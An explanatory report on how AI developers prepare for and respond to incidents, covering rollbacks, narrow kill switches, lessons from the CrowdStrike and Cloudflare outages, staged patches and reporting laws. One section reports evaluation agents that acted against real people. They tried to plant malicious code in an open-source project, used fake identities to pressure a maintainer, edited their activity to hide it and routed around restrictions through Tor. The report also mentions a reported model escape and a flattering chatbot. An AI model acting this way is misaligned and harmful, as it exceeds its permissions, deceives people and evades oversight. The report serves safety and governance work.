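### Old versions, narrow switches and substitutes

To be ready for a rollback, a developer needs a copy of the old weights, enough hardware to run them, and an old model that still works with the current prompts, tools and classifiers. The developer can check this by regularly sending a small share of ordinary traffic to the previous version. Otherwise engineers may discover during an emergency that the old model can't read a format introduced two months ago.

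A company that can only shut down its whole AI system will hesitate to do so, so it should build ways to shut down smaller parts. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy paper published in December, proposes that every AI agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, and permissions limited to its task and enforced by controls outside the model. A company should then be able to stop one misbehaving agent while thousands of others keep working. For the most consequential systems, Microsoft also wants an externally controlled safety brake that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. It specifies that the brake should be tested, since such controls can fail, as the kill switch reportedly did during OpenAI's escape in September.

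Customers also need a plan in case a developer restricts a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers could keep access through an approved list, return to a previous model, or fall back on ordinary software or human operators. They propose writing these plans into contracts, along with the developer's right to restrict the model. They warn that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a fallback may be riskier than limiting the role of AI in the first place.

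A less extreme problem is that people lose practice. If a hospital's staff haven't scheduled operations by hand for two years, they may not be able to adequately replace the model, whatever the contract's terms. The hospital could test this by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet morning.

### CrowdStrike's fast channel

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a sensor that runs deep inside Windows. In July 2024 the company had two ways of updating it. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor automatically and manually, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike separately released updates to the patterns the sensor looks for, and these had no staged rollout.

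At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file through the faster channel. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the file as a routine update to gather information on possible new attack techniques, so no emergency justified using that channel. The company withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, but by then the file had crashed more than 8 million Windows systems and left them in reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

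Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. The others could not start, so they could not download a correction. *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an anonymous write-up, describes how technicians had to start each computer in safe mode and delete the file, often after finding a recovery key for its encrypted disk. Ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the usual number of sensors were back online.

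The new file used a 21st field, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the checks missed the mismatch. In the automated tests, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first files the company released in this format also had wildcards there, and they worked. The program that checked new files was written on the assumption that the sensor supplied 21 fields, so it did not detect the mismatch either.

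Loading the file on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have exposed the fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 per cent of its customers' machines and stopped when they crashed, technicians would have had roughly 80,000 machines to repair instead of 8 million. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages, waiting at each stage to see how machines respond, and lets customers choose when to install them.

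AI companies similarly have a slow channel for releasing new weights and a fast one for editing prompts and adjusting classifier cut-offs. In an emergency, they are most likely to use the fast one.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. In the first week of December 2025, a serious vulnerability in React Server Components, software used to build websites, became public. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began raising the amount of each request its firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

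Engineers released this change gradually. On December 5 they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at that point and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. The shutdown command reached every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years. Websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare served returned errors for roughly 25 minutes.

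The urgent protective change had therefore gone through the usual stages, and the outage came from routine maintenance that seemed harmless. The engineers had followed a written procedure and used a kill switch that had helped in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on a kill switch that it has tested on web search but never on the tool that runs code.

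Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers began to reverse the change 21 minutes later, and traffic recovered within about a minute. A system that automatically undid the latest change when errors jumped could probably have avoided most of that 21-minute delay.

Cloudflare had suffered a similar, longer outage on November 18 and had told customers how it would prevent another, but it had not finished the work before the second outage. It then halted all changes to its network until it had better rollback systems. That was probably wise, though a freeze makes it harder for a security company to respond to the next vulnerability.

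Cloudflare also decided that when a configuration file is corrupt, its software should return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it, instead of rejecting it. AI developers have to make the same choice about their classifiers. If a biology classifier crashes, the company can let the model answer everything or send every request to a weaker model until engineers restart the classifier. Using the weaker model is better where one missed request could be catastrophic, but for a filter that catches swearing, it would make sense to let everything through.

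### Staging an urgent patch

Even when a model is doing harm, a short staged rollout may have little downside. In the earlier example of a hurried classifier patch on a service with 10 million requests a day, applying the patch to 1 per cent of traffic for an hour would cover about 4,200 requests. The old classifier would block about two of them and the patched one about 21, so staff would quickly notice the increase. They would notice within seconds if a patch blocked everything.

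Holding the patch back from the other 99 per cent for that hour would let through about 0.4 extra harmful requests on average. This is usually worth accepting to avoid a fault that affects every user. If even one such request might lead to a catastrophe, the company can send all requests on the subject to a fallback model for the hour.

Rare faults are much harder to find with a staged rollout. Suppose an update to a chatbot with two million conversations a day produces one dangerous answer in every 100,000. A first stage of 1 per cent covers 20,000 conversations a day. The company would need about 300,000 conversations, or 15 days, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such answer, and somebody would still have to recognise it. Staged rollouts with automatic stops are good at catching crashes and surges in refusals, but developers need targeted tests for rare, dangerous behaviour.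 OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o did not catch the flattery because the company was not measuring it.

### Contained in an hour, unnoticed for up to three days

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026 while testing seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks. To see the models' full abilities, staff gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

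In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

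AISI was well prepared to stop an evaluation. On the morning of July 28, a security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

AISI was much less prepared to notice that an evaluation needed stopping. The agents' unauthorised actions had begun on July 25, and some went undetected for up to about three days. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation. Its general security monitoring caught the problem only because an agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had found a less conspicuous route, the activity might have continued for longer.

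AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Developers could avoid the same lapse by reviewing agents' permissions whenever a more capable model arrives.

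### What companies have in place

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of these policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored five companies in July 2025 on whether they had defined the relevant procedures.

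| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| A named owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

xAI tied for the best score on escalation and had by far the best on named owners. Six months later, Grok's image editor stayed on for days after regulators complained. One explanation is that companies write these procedures with weapons and cyberattacks in mind, so staff may not think of using them for sexualised pictures. Another is that a procedure makes little difference if the company's leaders want to keep the feature running.

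Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025) reports that one developer has an emergency plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, which is similar to what O'Brien and colleagues called for in 2023. The report found no public control plan for another developer.

Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. A trigger defined this way is hard to use in an emergency because staff have to agree on how risky competitors' models are before they can act.

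### Legal duties to correct and report

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers of correction. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine one that refuses. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that developers can follow to show they comply.

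California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report those incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but is not yet in force.

| Law | In force | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
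| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

The state laws concentrate on catastrophes. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images would probably both fall outside it.

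### Do deadlines rush the diagnosis?

A short deadline could push a company to name a cause before it knows what the cause was. Even without a legal deadline, OpenAI's first explanation of GPT-4o's flattery was incomplete, and xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts, published four days after the change, left out an instruction that may have contributed to them.

CrowdStrike's reports suggest that companies can avoid the problem by publishing a preliminary review before the full analysis. Five days after the crash, CrowdStrike published a preliminary review that attributed it to a bug in the program that checked new files. The full analysis took 18 days and found that this bug had combined with a mismatch in the sensor, a missing safety check and inadequate tests. If the law had required a complete diagnosis in 15 days, CrowdStrike would have had to rush or miss the deadline. But the preliminary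 review, though incomplete, was accurate and gave customers the information they needed most.

The EU code similarly requires a developer to follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the first report, the developer can describe what happened and what it has done to contain the incident, without yet giving the cause. Somebody still has to write that report during the incident, so the plan should assign it to a person who isn't also repairing the model.

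Microsoft's policy paper proposes separating the mandatory reporting of serious incidents from joint work to contain them, and from the protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. This is sensible because a company may speak less freely to officials helping with a repair if the conversation could lead to a fine.

Reporting deadlines probably help most by preventing long silences, such as the 84 days that Australia says it waited to hear from OpenAI. They don't speed up detection, because they start only when the company learns of the incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will therefore have less to report and can report it later.
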